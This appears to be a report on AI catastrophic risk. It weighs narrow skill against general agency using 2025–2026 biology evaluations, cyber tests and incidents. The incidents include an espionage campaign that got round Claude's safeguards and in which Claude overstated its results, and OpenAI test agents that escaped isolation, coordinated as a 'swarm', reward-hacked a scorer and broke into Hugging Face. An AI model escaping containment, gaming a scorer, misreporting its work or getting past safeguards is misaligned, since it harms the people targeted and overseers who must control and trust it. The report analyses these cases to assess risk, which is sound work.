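None of the systems resisted correction, either. A five-second pause was enough to interrupt the Flash Crash. Meta changed its feed 63 times around one election, and the algorithm did not interfere. In this respect the systems were like Carlsmith's faulty electricity grid. A recommender that represents people as click histories cannot recognise an attempt to switch it off, let alone plan against one.

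But a company may not want to switch off such an algorithm, so it can keep running even without a drive to survive. Russell said in the podcast that companies are under pressure not to change an algorithm that brings in a lot of revenue. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by Facebook employees that the company eventually withdrew its emergency election safeguards for the sake of growth. The harm may also be hard to prove, since the company holds the data and can change the algorithm without telling the researchers studying it.

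This protection is weaker than an agent's own resistance would be. A company defends an algorithm while it is profitable and the harm is uncertain, but has much less reason to once the harm is obvious and governments threaten to close it down. Harm from simple-goal algorithms is therefore most likely to continue when it is slow, spread out and easy to dispute, such as higher prices or angrier politics. Ten million deaths would be very hard to dispute, so the more credible danger is that a slow effect makes a war or an atrocity more likely, and that the killing starts before anyone agrees about the cause.

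Russell expects the problem to grow as algorithms improve. He says future systems could be much more effective because they would know that people exist and have minds with particular weaknesses, so "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". In 2026, AI agents entered real computer systems while pursuing a test score, a warning that a more capable system can find much more harmful ways to pursue a simple measure. But a system that understands human psychology well enough to manipulate whole populations is no longer very narrow. If it also uses that understanding to plan, it has much of what Carlsmith means by strategic awareness.

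## How much has AI skill in biology added to the danger of an attack?

People who think narrow skill is enough for a catastrophe usually give biology as their example. A pathogen spreads by itself once someone has released it, whereas a social media feed does its damage slowly and through other people's choices.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argues that two kinds of AI could add to this danger in different ways. Biological design tools are trained on biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. He expects them mainly to increase the worst harm that experts could do. General language models explain, plan and troubleshoot, and he expects them mainly to let more people do what experts already can. Together, the two kinds might let many more people cause the worst harm. In 2023 he called these risks largely speculative.

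### Design tools and the worst case

The best-known demonstration involved chemistry. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues took a drug-discovery model that normally avoids toxic molecules and changed its objective to seek them. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and some new, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026).

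This is one of the clearest examples of dangerous narrow AI. The model worked in one field and did no planning, and a person only had to change what it searched for. But turning its list of candidates into a weapon would still take a lot of work. Someone would have to find out which molecules were as toxic as predicted, then make and deliver them.

Biology's nearest equivalent came in September 2025, when researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute released a study of AI-designed virus genomes. They worked with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and chose ones that cannot infect people. Of the 285 designs they made and tested, 16 worked, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. Some reproduced faster than the natural virus they were modeled on. One contained a protein from a more distant relative,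 a change that human engineers had tried and failed to make.

Some people doubt that the designs were new in an interesting sense. The researchers had given their AI extra training on the natural virus and thousands of its relatives. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the blogger eukaryote (2026), who has an academic background in bacteriophages, compares this to training a language model on many copies of one famous poem and then admiring the poem it writes. Chan and colleagues cite work that found viable designs very similar to known sequences, but they add that limited novelty does not remove the safety concern. That seems right, since a small change to a dangerous virus could make it worse, though the AI would then have contributed only that change. AI tools can already predict some effects of such changes. Chan and colleagues report that one genome model, after further training,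 had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

A tool that can predict one property of a virus may not be able to predict how dangerous the virus would be. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes a "distinct lack of empirical data" about the risks of biological AI tools. A summary figure in the report describes the models as limited in their ability to predict pathogenesis, the way an infection causes disease. The bacteriophage researchers could work around this kind of weakness because they could make hundreds of designs and see which ones killed bacteria. A person designing a human pathogen has no comparable way to find out how it would behave in a population.

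Chan and colleagues rank several achievements that people often confuse. Predicting a protein's shape, at which AlphaFold is superhuman, is near the bottom. Above it, in ascending order, are designing a protein that works, writing a whole genome, getting a viable organism from that genome, and getting a dangerous organism. The bacteriophage study produced viable organisms, though very simple ones. As of September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in experiments.

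Sandbrink's worst case is more extreme still. Some biologists hypothesise that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing their hosts, and he suggests that a design tool might eventually produce pathogens that escape it. He thinks these could be worse than anything nature would produce, possibly bad enough to threaten humanity's existence. But he thinks terrorists are unlikely to use one, because few people have the motive and designing it would still take considerable skill, time and resources. He also worries that more predictable biological weapons could be more tempting to governments. The United States left its biological weapons of the 1960s out of its war plans partly because they might have harmed its own troops.

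### A gap in the screening of DNA orders

Design tools have had a more concrete effect on one defence, the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous, and much of that software looks for similarity to known threats. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available AI tools to redesign proteins of concern and found that the software missed thousands of the redesigned versions.

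The same team then developed and deployed patches that greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to keep their original function. This is what we would expect if catastrophic risk requires general agency. The design software did not resist, so people found the weakness and repaired much of it before any known attack. But the repair is not permanent. In a comment on the study published by the Science Media Centre, an expert described the harder problem of recognising dangerous proteins that nobody has seen before.

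Screening also protects only against orders that go through it. New US rules for ordering synthetic DNA drew tempered praise from biosecurity experts, according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* in November 2026. Restricting the design tools would be difficult. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

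### The Virology Capabilities Test

There is much more evidence about language models, most of it from written tests. The most widely cited test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues at the non-profit SecureBio and elsewhere introduced in 2025. Its 322 questions are about what to do when laboratory work goes wrong, and are meant to test the practical knowledge that textbooks leave out.

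| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | 22% |
| Novices with language models (published February 2026) | 28% |
| Best model in the original 2025 study | 44% |
| Newest models alone, as of May 2026 | 55–61% |

The 2025 comparison comes from Chan and colleagues. The later scores come from the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, which puts the newest models on a par with teams of top virologists. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields.

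With a language model's help, people with little training in biology scored slightly higher than specialists but far lower than the newest models did alone, although they may have used weaker models. Even when a model can give an expert answer, a novice may not ask for it properly or recognise it next to a wrong one.

"Uplift" usually means how much better people perform with an AI system than without one. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based tasks. Earlier studies had found much less uplift. OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild improvement, which could have been chance. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans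 that people wrote with and without a model.

None of this involved laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developers, gives the model's score on the virology test but warns that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

### What happened in a real laboratory

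*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models' knowledge helps novices do laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and the assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

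The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models made anyone worse. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had expected the models to help, predicting that 27% of people would complete the tasks with them and 12% without.

Other results favored the models. People with access to them got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without one, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So a model could make success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

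Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting this. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes only that the result gives some confidence there was no *large* effect.

The trial was easier than an attack in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, hide what they were doing or combine their separate tasks into one project. An attack involves several difficult steps, so help with one may barely raise the chance of success. On the other hand, the participants were novices and had only eight weeks. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the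 answers.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. The participants had mid-2025 models, and got GPT-5 only in the second half of the study. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to be public.

### Is skill with the hands the bottleneck?

Many biologists would explain the trial's result by tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. On this view, a novice can get a perfect procedure from a language model and still fail to carry it out. The trained virologist who ran the biological weapons work of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, failed at an important laboratory task despite having the written protocols.

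Sandbrink divides tacit knowledge into three types. *Somatic* knowledge is physical skill, such as the feel of using a pipette, and a chatbot can do little to teach it. *Weak* tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that an expert could put into words but nobody has written down. *Communal* knowledge is spread among people with different specialities. A good AI assistant could supply much of the last two. Sandbrink thinks tailored advice might have helped even Aum's virologist, though the cult had other problems.

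The trial gives some reason to doubt that hands-on skill is the main obstacle. More than half of the novices who had only the internet managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard because it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, so watching someone do a task may replace some of the apprenticeship that experts assume is necessary.

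*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study by SecureBio and RAND, attributes much of the failure to the models. It used the participants' chats and notebooks to reconstruct what went wrong in one task. Before doing any bench work, participants had to make some choices that required only a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the language-model group went into their last attempt with choices that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original coding had suggested that 56 people chose correctly, which put the success rate at 21% and made the problem look like a lack of hand skill.

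The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, since people who got the choices right may also have been more careful at the bench. It still affects how to interpret the trial. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models should help, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. That is a reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but the trial is still needed because people can also misuse good advice.

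The other reply to the tacit-knowledge objection is that machines may do the handwork. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Sandbrink says the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes were limited by the number of people who had to keep them secret, and automation could also reduce that number. But the owner of a robotic laboratory can check what customers are doing with it. For now, automation seems much more useful to a state or a well-funded group than to a lone attacker.

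An AI system that ran such a laboratory would need some agency, but a person could set its goal. As of October 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no known public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project on its own initiative or had run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

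AI companies can't wait for a trial of every model, so they judge the risk before release. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which roughly follow Sandbrink's distinction. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a *known* weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of *new* ones.

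In its June 2026 system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", about Mythos 5.1 in September.

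These are a company's opinions of its own products. The CB-1 judgement is also hard to reconcile with the trial, in which novices with language models did no better overall than those without. This may be because the models improved a great deal in the year between the two, and because the judgement concerns people with a technical background, who are not quite novices. Anthropic may also be acting out of caution, since wrongly judging a model harmless would be more dangerous than wrongly judging it harmful. This evidence doesn't show how many people would use such help to attack anyone.

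Safeguards reduce the danger only if they are hard to get around. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users had got around its biological safeguards. These users were working scientists, and the company did not claim they meant harm, but people who do mean harm could look for the same gaps.

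CB-2 also shows that general and specialised AI are merging. Mythos is a general model, but the threshold concerns something that Sandbrink expected mainly from specialised tools. He did foresee that language models might eventually become the most powerful design tools, and Chan and colleagues report that Claude has already independently designed new proteins that worked in the laboratory. Biology is therefore a weaker example of *narrow* danger than its reputation suggests, because the specialised tools still need an expert to use them and the systems that might supply that expertise are broad. It is a better example of how AI could be dangerous without having goals of its own, since a model good enough to replace a rare expert could do so for anyone who got past its safeguards.

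## What do the cyber tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026 show?

Skill, human direction and agency are easiest to tell apart in computer security, because an AI system can carry out a whole attack through software and investigators can read its logs afterwards to see which decisions people made. The cases from 2025 and 2026 include programs that did one task on their own, models that attacked a network on request, spies who gave a model its targets, and agents that broke into a company nobody had told them to attack.

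### Programs that find and repair flaws

In August 2025 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that find and repair security flaws in software. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of real-world code. The rules banned human involvement during the contest, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second.

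The seven finalists' systems together found 86% of the planted flaws (54) and patched 68% (43), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

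These systems had considerable autonomy but did only one job, although their components included general language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. DARPA's programme manager told Cybersecurity Dive that the advance came from combining such models with traditional tools for analysing code. Drexler came to expect a similar arrangement, in which a general model has a limited role.

An attacker could use the same skill, since proving that a flaw exists is part of exploiting it, and DARPA planned to make all seven systems public. But the contest left out most of an attack, including choosing a victim, entering a network, avoiding detection and using the access gained. The systems also wrote repairs, so this narrow skill may help defenders at least as much as attackers, as long as people install the repairs.

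### A 32-step attack on request

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" that covers much more of an attack. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

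With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be luck. Better evidence of improvement comes from AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of system that controls industrial machinery. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished it, but the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

In a long attack, small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 90% chance of completing each one would finish only about 3% of the time, since 0.9³² ≈ 0.034. Finishing 30% of the time would require about 96.3% reliability at each step, and finishing 60% of the time about 98.4%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, but the calculation suggests how a model that almost always fails could be followed by one that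 often succeeds, without a dramatic change in skill.

AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than they would have on either trend. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits well.

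None of this shows a model attacking on its own initiative. AISI's staff told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access. The networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

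The tests show considerable planning. A model that only answered questions could not have finished them, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. AISI also thinks that cyber skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a company that builds a good programming agent will probably find that it is also good at hacking, and a rule that covered only specialised hacking tools would not cover it.

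Cyber skill also spreads to models that anyone can download. In 2025, AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones at cyber tasks, and it later found a smaller gap. It could not say whether they would catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Spies with a fast assistant

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign in which people set the goal and an AI model carried out most of the operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group got around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude and tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to a summary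 by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

The human operators chose the targets and built the software that connected Claude to its tools. They also made the main decisions, such as when to move from exploring a network to breaking in, and which data to take. Anthropic estimated that each operation needed perhaps four to six of these decisions. Claude explored networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords, sorted data and wrote up what it had done, often making several requests a second. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source software, so the group gained speed and labour more than any new technique.

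The group got into only a small number of its targets. Claude sometimes overstated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. After it detected the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations.

The 80% to 90% figure is the company's own estimate of the share of the work, not of how much each part mattered. The remaining 10% to 20% included setting the attack's purpose, choosing the victims and deciding to steal.

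The campaign is good evidence that an AI system can do serious harm without having an aim of its own. It is weaker evidence that agency is unnecessary, because Claude had to plan the steps of each task. It is also poor evidence that narrow skill is enough, because the model that searched networks on the spies' behalf was the same kind that other customers used for ordinary programming.

### The Hugging Face breach

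In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had chosen the target. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both restrictions before breaking into Hugging Face.

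Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

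The incident began with tasks that had no proper solution. OpenAI's models had never before solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They started looking for ways to fool the scorer and hoped to learn how it worked from data held by Hugging Face.

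The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and classify the reasons they gave for joining. Most agents gave several reasons.

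| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Doing a job that another agent had assigned, or sharing out the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
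| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100. These numbers are rough because the investigators did not have time to check them in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the classifying, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what produces its behaviour.

### General agency, or strong skill and a simple goal?

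The argument that the agents had a simple goal is that they were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. It found that training had reinforced similar cheating in the internal model.

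Less dramatic cheating is common. The Decoder reports that all five leading models in an AISI study broke the rules of cyber tests, at rates ranging from 7.8% to 14.1% of attempts. Such cheating doesn't require a hidden goal. Earlier recommender systems and pricing programs also optimized a metric in ways their owners had not planned.

But those programs could not have broken into Hugging Face. The agents read a research paper, inferred how a scorer might work, searched the internet for passwords and planned over several days. They divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn more about the scorer. This took broad competence and a model of the world, which the agents used to pursue a goal, so they meet this report's definition of general agency.

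So the two readings are compatible, as they are for Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Two-thirds of the agents in the table sought infrastructure or passwords, as instrumental convergence would predict. The incident therefore supports the classic argument more than it supports the claim that narrow skill is enough. It also shows that an agent can do harm nobody asked for without having a lasting aim of its own, since the goal of passing a test can be enough.

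The agents' goals did not always stay simple, either. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and worked for what they called the "collective" or the "swarm". OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because it had trained models to work in teams on other tasks, and they then did the same where they were not supposed to. Agents also took on goals from one another without much suspicion. One that had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems went ahead after another agent told it to. Developers who rely on giving each agent a small, safe goal have to allow for the fact that it may pick up a different one from other agents.

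The agents were much less strategic about people. They put great effort into fooling an automatic scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive humans. When Hugging Face locked them out, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. The dangerous system Carlsmith describes would have understood that someone was trying to stop it. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). However, the investigators found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human.

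How the models were deployed mattered a great deal. In later tests, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software from ChatGPT. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but had not switched it on for these tests. It estimates that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

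People regained control fairly easily. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process had ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining ones on the 13th. But other agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July, and OpenAI did not realize until the 20th that its own agents had breached Hugging Face. This was a serious failure of oversight, but not loss of control as defined here, because people still had a clear way to stop the agents once they noticed. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot".

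### How far this is from a catastrophe

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. This would be a serious crime if a person did it, but the harm was far less than that of ten million deaths.

Much worse cyberattacks happened without advanced AI. The most expensive is probably NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread by itself between computers, permanently scrambled their data and crippled companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. That is about 1% of the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and NotPetya has no confirmed death toll.

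NotPetya was an extremely narrow program that people aimed at a country. It had no understanding of the world and made no plans, yet it did far more damage than 700 general agents did in 2026. One of its main ways of spreading used a flaw that Microsoft had repaired three months earlier, so superhuman skill at finding new flaws would have added little to that part of the attack. The attack supports the view that a narrow tool in human hands can cause large-scale harm. But NotPetya fell far short of the threshold even though it spread around the world, which suggests how much more damage such a tool would have to do to reach it.

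A cyberattack can kill on a large scale only if it stops something people need to live and keeps it stopped. When hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, workers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. An attack on many countries' power, water and hospitals at once would be much harder to recover from. But the attacker would have to get into many different systems, some of them well defended, and then keep undoing the repairs, and AISI's tests didn't measure either ability.

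In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out entire new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. A specialised tool could in principle do the first. The second requires an agent, though a person can still supply the goal.

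The framework behind the "Critical" designation is concerned with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Catastrophic" in this report means ten million deaths, a far higher bar. OpenAI also made the designation itself, and it limited access to the model's full cyber abilities.

Later tests suggest that models still carry out attacks that nobody requested. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a victim by tampering with software that it relies on. NotPetya began this way, through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program.

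As of early October 2026, no publicly reported attack by AI agents seems to have caused damage on NotPetya's scale. A future attack could do so without much strategy, because a worm needs only to spread faster than people can disconnect their machines. But to keep essential services down for weeks, the AI system would have to adapt as engineers replaced equipment and changed their defences, or a determined group of people would have to keep directing it.

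## Is misuse limited by how few people are both able and willing?

Very few people want to kill millions of strangers, and most of those who do lack the skill. This is probably a large part of why nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with a biological weapon, although the relevant knowledge has been spreading for decades. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

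Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that this protection may not last. He thinks ability and motive may even be negatively correlated today. Someone who could release a plague probably has a PhD in molecular biology, a promising career, a stable personality and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but can't make a virus. Exceptions such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher suspected of sending the anthrax letters, are rare.

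AI could remove this limit by giving a virologist's skills to a loner who wants to cause harm. Amodei worries less about a model reciting facts than about one guiding someone step by step through weeks or months of work, as technical support does for a person with a computer problem.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the idea that skilled people rarely want to kill. Amodei replies that if an attack takes a lot of skill, the people who succeed will be skilled even if most people with the motive are not. That is logically sound, but it also means we can't use the record of successful attackers to estimate how many unskilled people would attack if they could.

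Amodei takes more seriously another objection, that people who could use a biological weapon might not want to. It could infect them, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and it doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. Most disturbed people may also lack the patience for months of work. Methods of murder seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, without any change in technology to explain the shift. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", since fashions change and some ideological terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, plan patiently. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years and millions of people.

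### Putting the argument into numbers

A simple model makes the argument easier to examine:

expected successful attacks a year = W × a × t × s,

where W is the number of people willing to commit mass murder, a is the share of them who are able to, t is the chance that a willing and able person makes an attempt in a given year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 people in the world are willing to carry out an attack, 1 in 1,000 of them is able to, each person who is both willing and able has a 1% chance of trying each year, and 10% of attempts succeed. That gives an average of 800 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0008 successful attacks a year, or one every 1,250 years. If AI raises the able share to 1 in 20, the average rises to 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. The chance of at least one successful attack in a decade rises from about 0.8%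 to about 33%.

| What AI changes | Able share | Yearly attempt rate | Success rate | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 0.0008 |
| It makes unskilled people able | 1 in 20 | 1% | 10% | 0.04 |
| It does so, but most of them lack the patience to try | 1 in 20 | 0.2% | 10% | 0.008 |
| It helps only people who are already able | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 0.0016 |

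Doubling any one input doubles the result, but the share of people capable of catastrophic misuse matters most here because it has the most room to grow. It starts near zero and can rise a thousandfold, whereas the success rate can rise only tenfold.

The bottom row fits Sandbrink's biological design tools, which mainly help experts. These tools might also make a weapon deadlier, an effect the model doesn't include. The far larger increase, from giving unskilled people the ability, would have to come from general language models.

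Expected attacks depend on the share of willing people, rather than of the public, who are able to carry one out. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people are able, but only 1 in 10,000 of the willing are, because skill and motive rarely go together. If AI then makes 1 in 20 people able regardless of training, ability among the public rises 50-fold, while expected attacks rise 500-fold. The extra factor of ten comes from removing the negative correlation between ability and motive that Amodei describes.

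Laboratory trials can't measure that extra factor, because their volunteers don't want to kill anyone. Real attackers might be less patient and organised than a biology student, or far more determined. Uplift was too small to detect in the mid-2025 trial, but even a perfect measurement of it would leave us uncertain what share of the people willing to attack are able to.

### What attackers have managed so far

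The Aum Shinrikyo cult had motive, money and some scientific training. It spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, according to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). Its lead biological expert, Seiichi Endo, had studied virology at Kyoto University. Yet its biological programme failed, and when the cult killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, it used sarin, a chemical weapon.

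For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied the cult's weapons programmes, partly by interviewing members in prison. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. At the report's launch, he said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's hierarchy helped it start and fund its weapons programmes but distorted how it developed and assessed them.

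A degree and a large budget did not make Aum Shinrikyo able to cause mass death, which suggests that very few of the people willing to do so in the 1990s were able to. But Aum was also a large, rich and patient organisation, so it fits poorly with the idea that people who want mass death are mostly disorganised loners.

Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. People acting alone who sought biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 cases. He warns that such databases probably miss many failures. He reports no case of terrorists causing an epidemic, which is much harder than obtaining an agent.

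Experts have made more pessimistic predictions than this before. In a survey that Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005, experts put the chance of an attack with one of these four kinds of weapon within five years at 50%. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how prominent people predicted, after Aum's attack, that a mass-casualty attack would happen within five or ten years. No such attack came. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it doesn't show that few people are willing, because willing people who expect to fail may never try.

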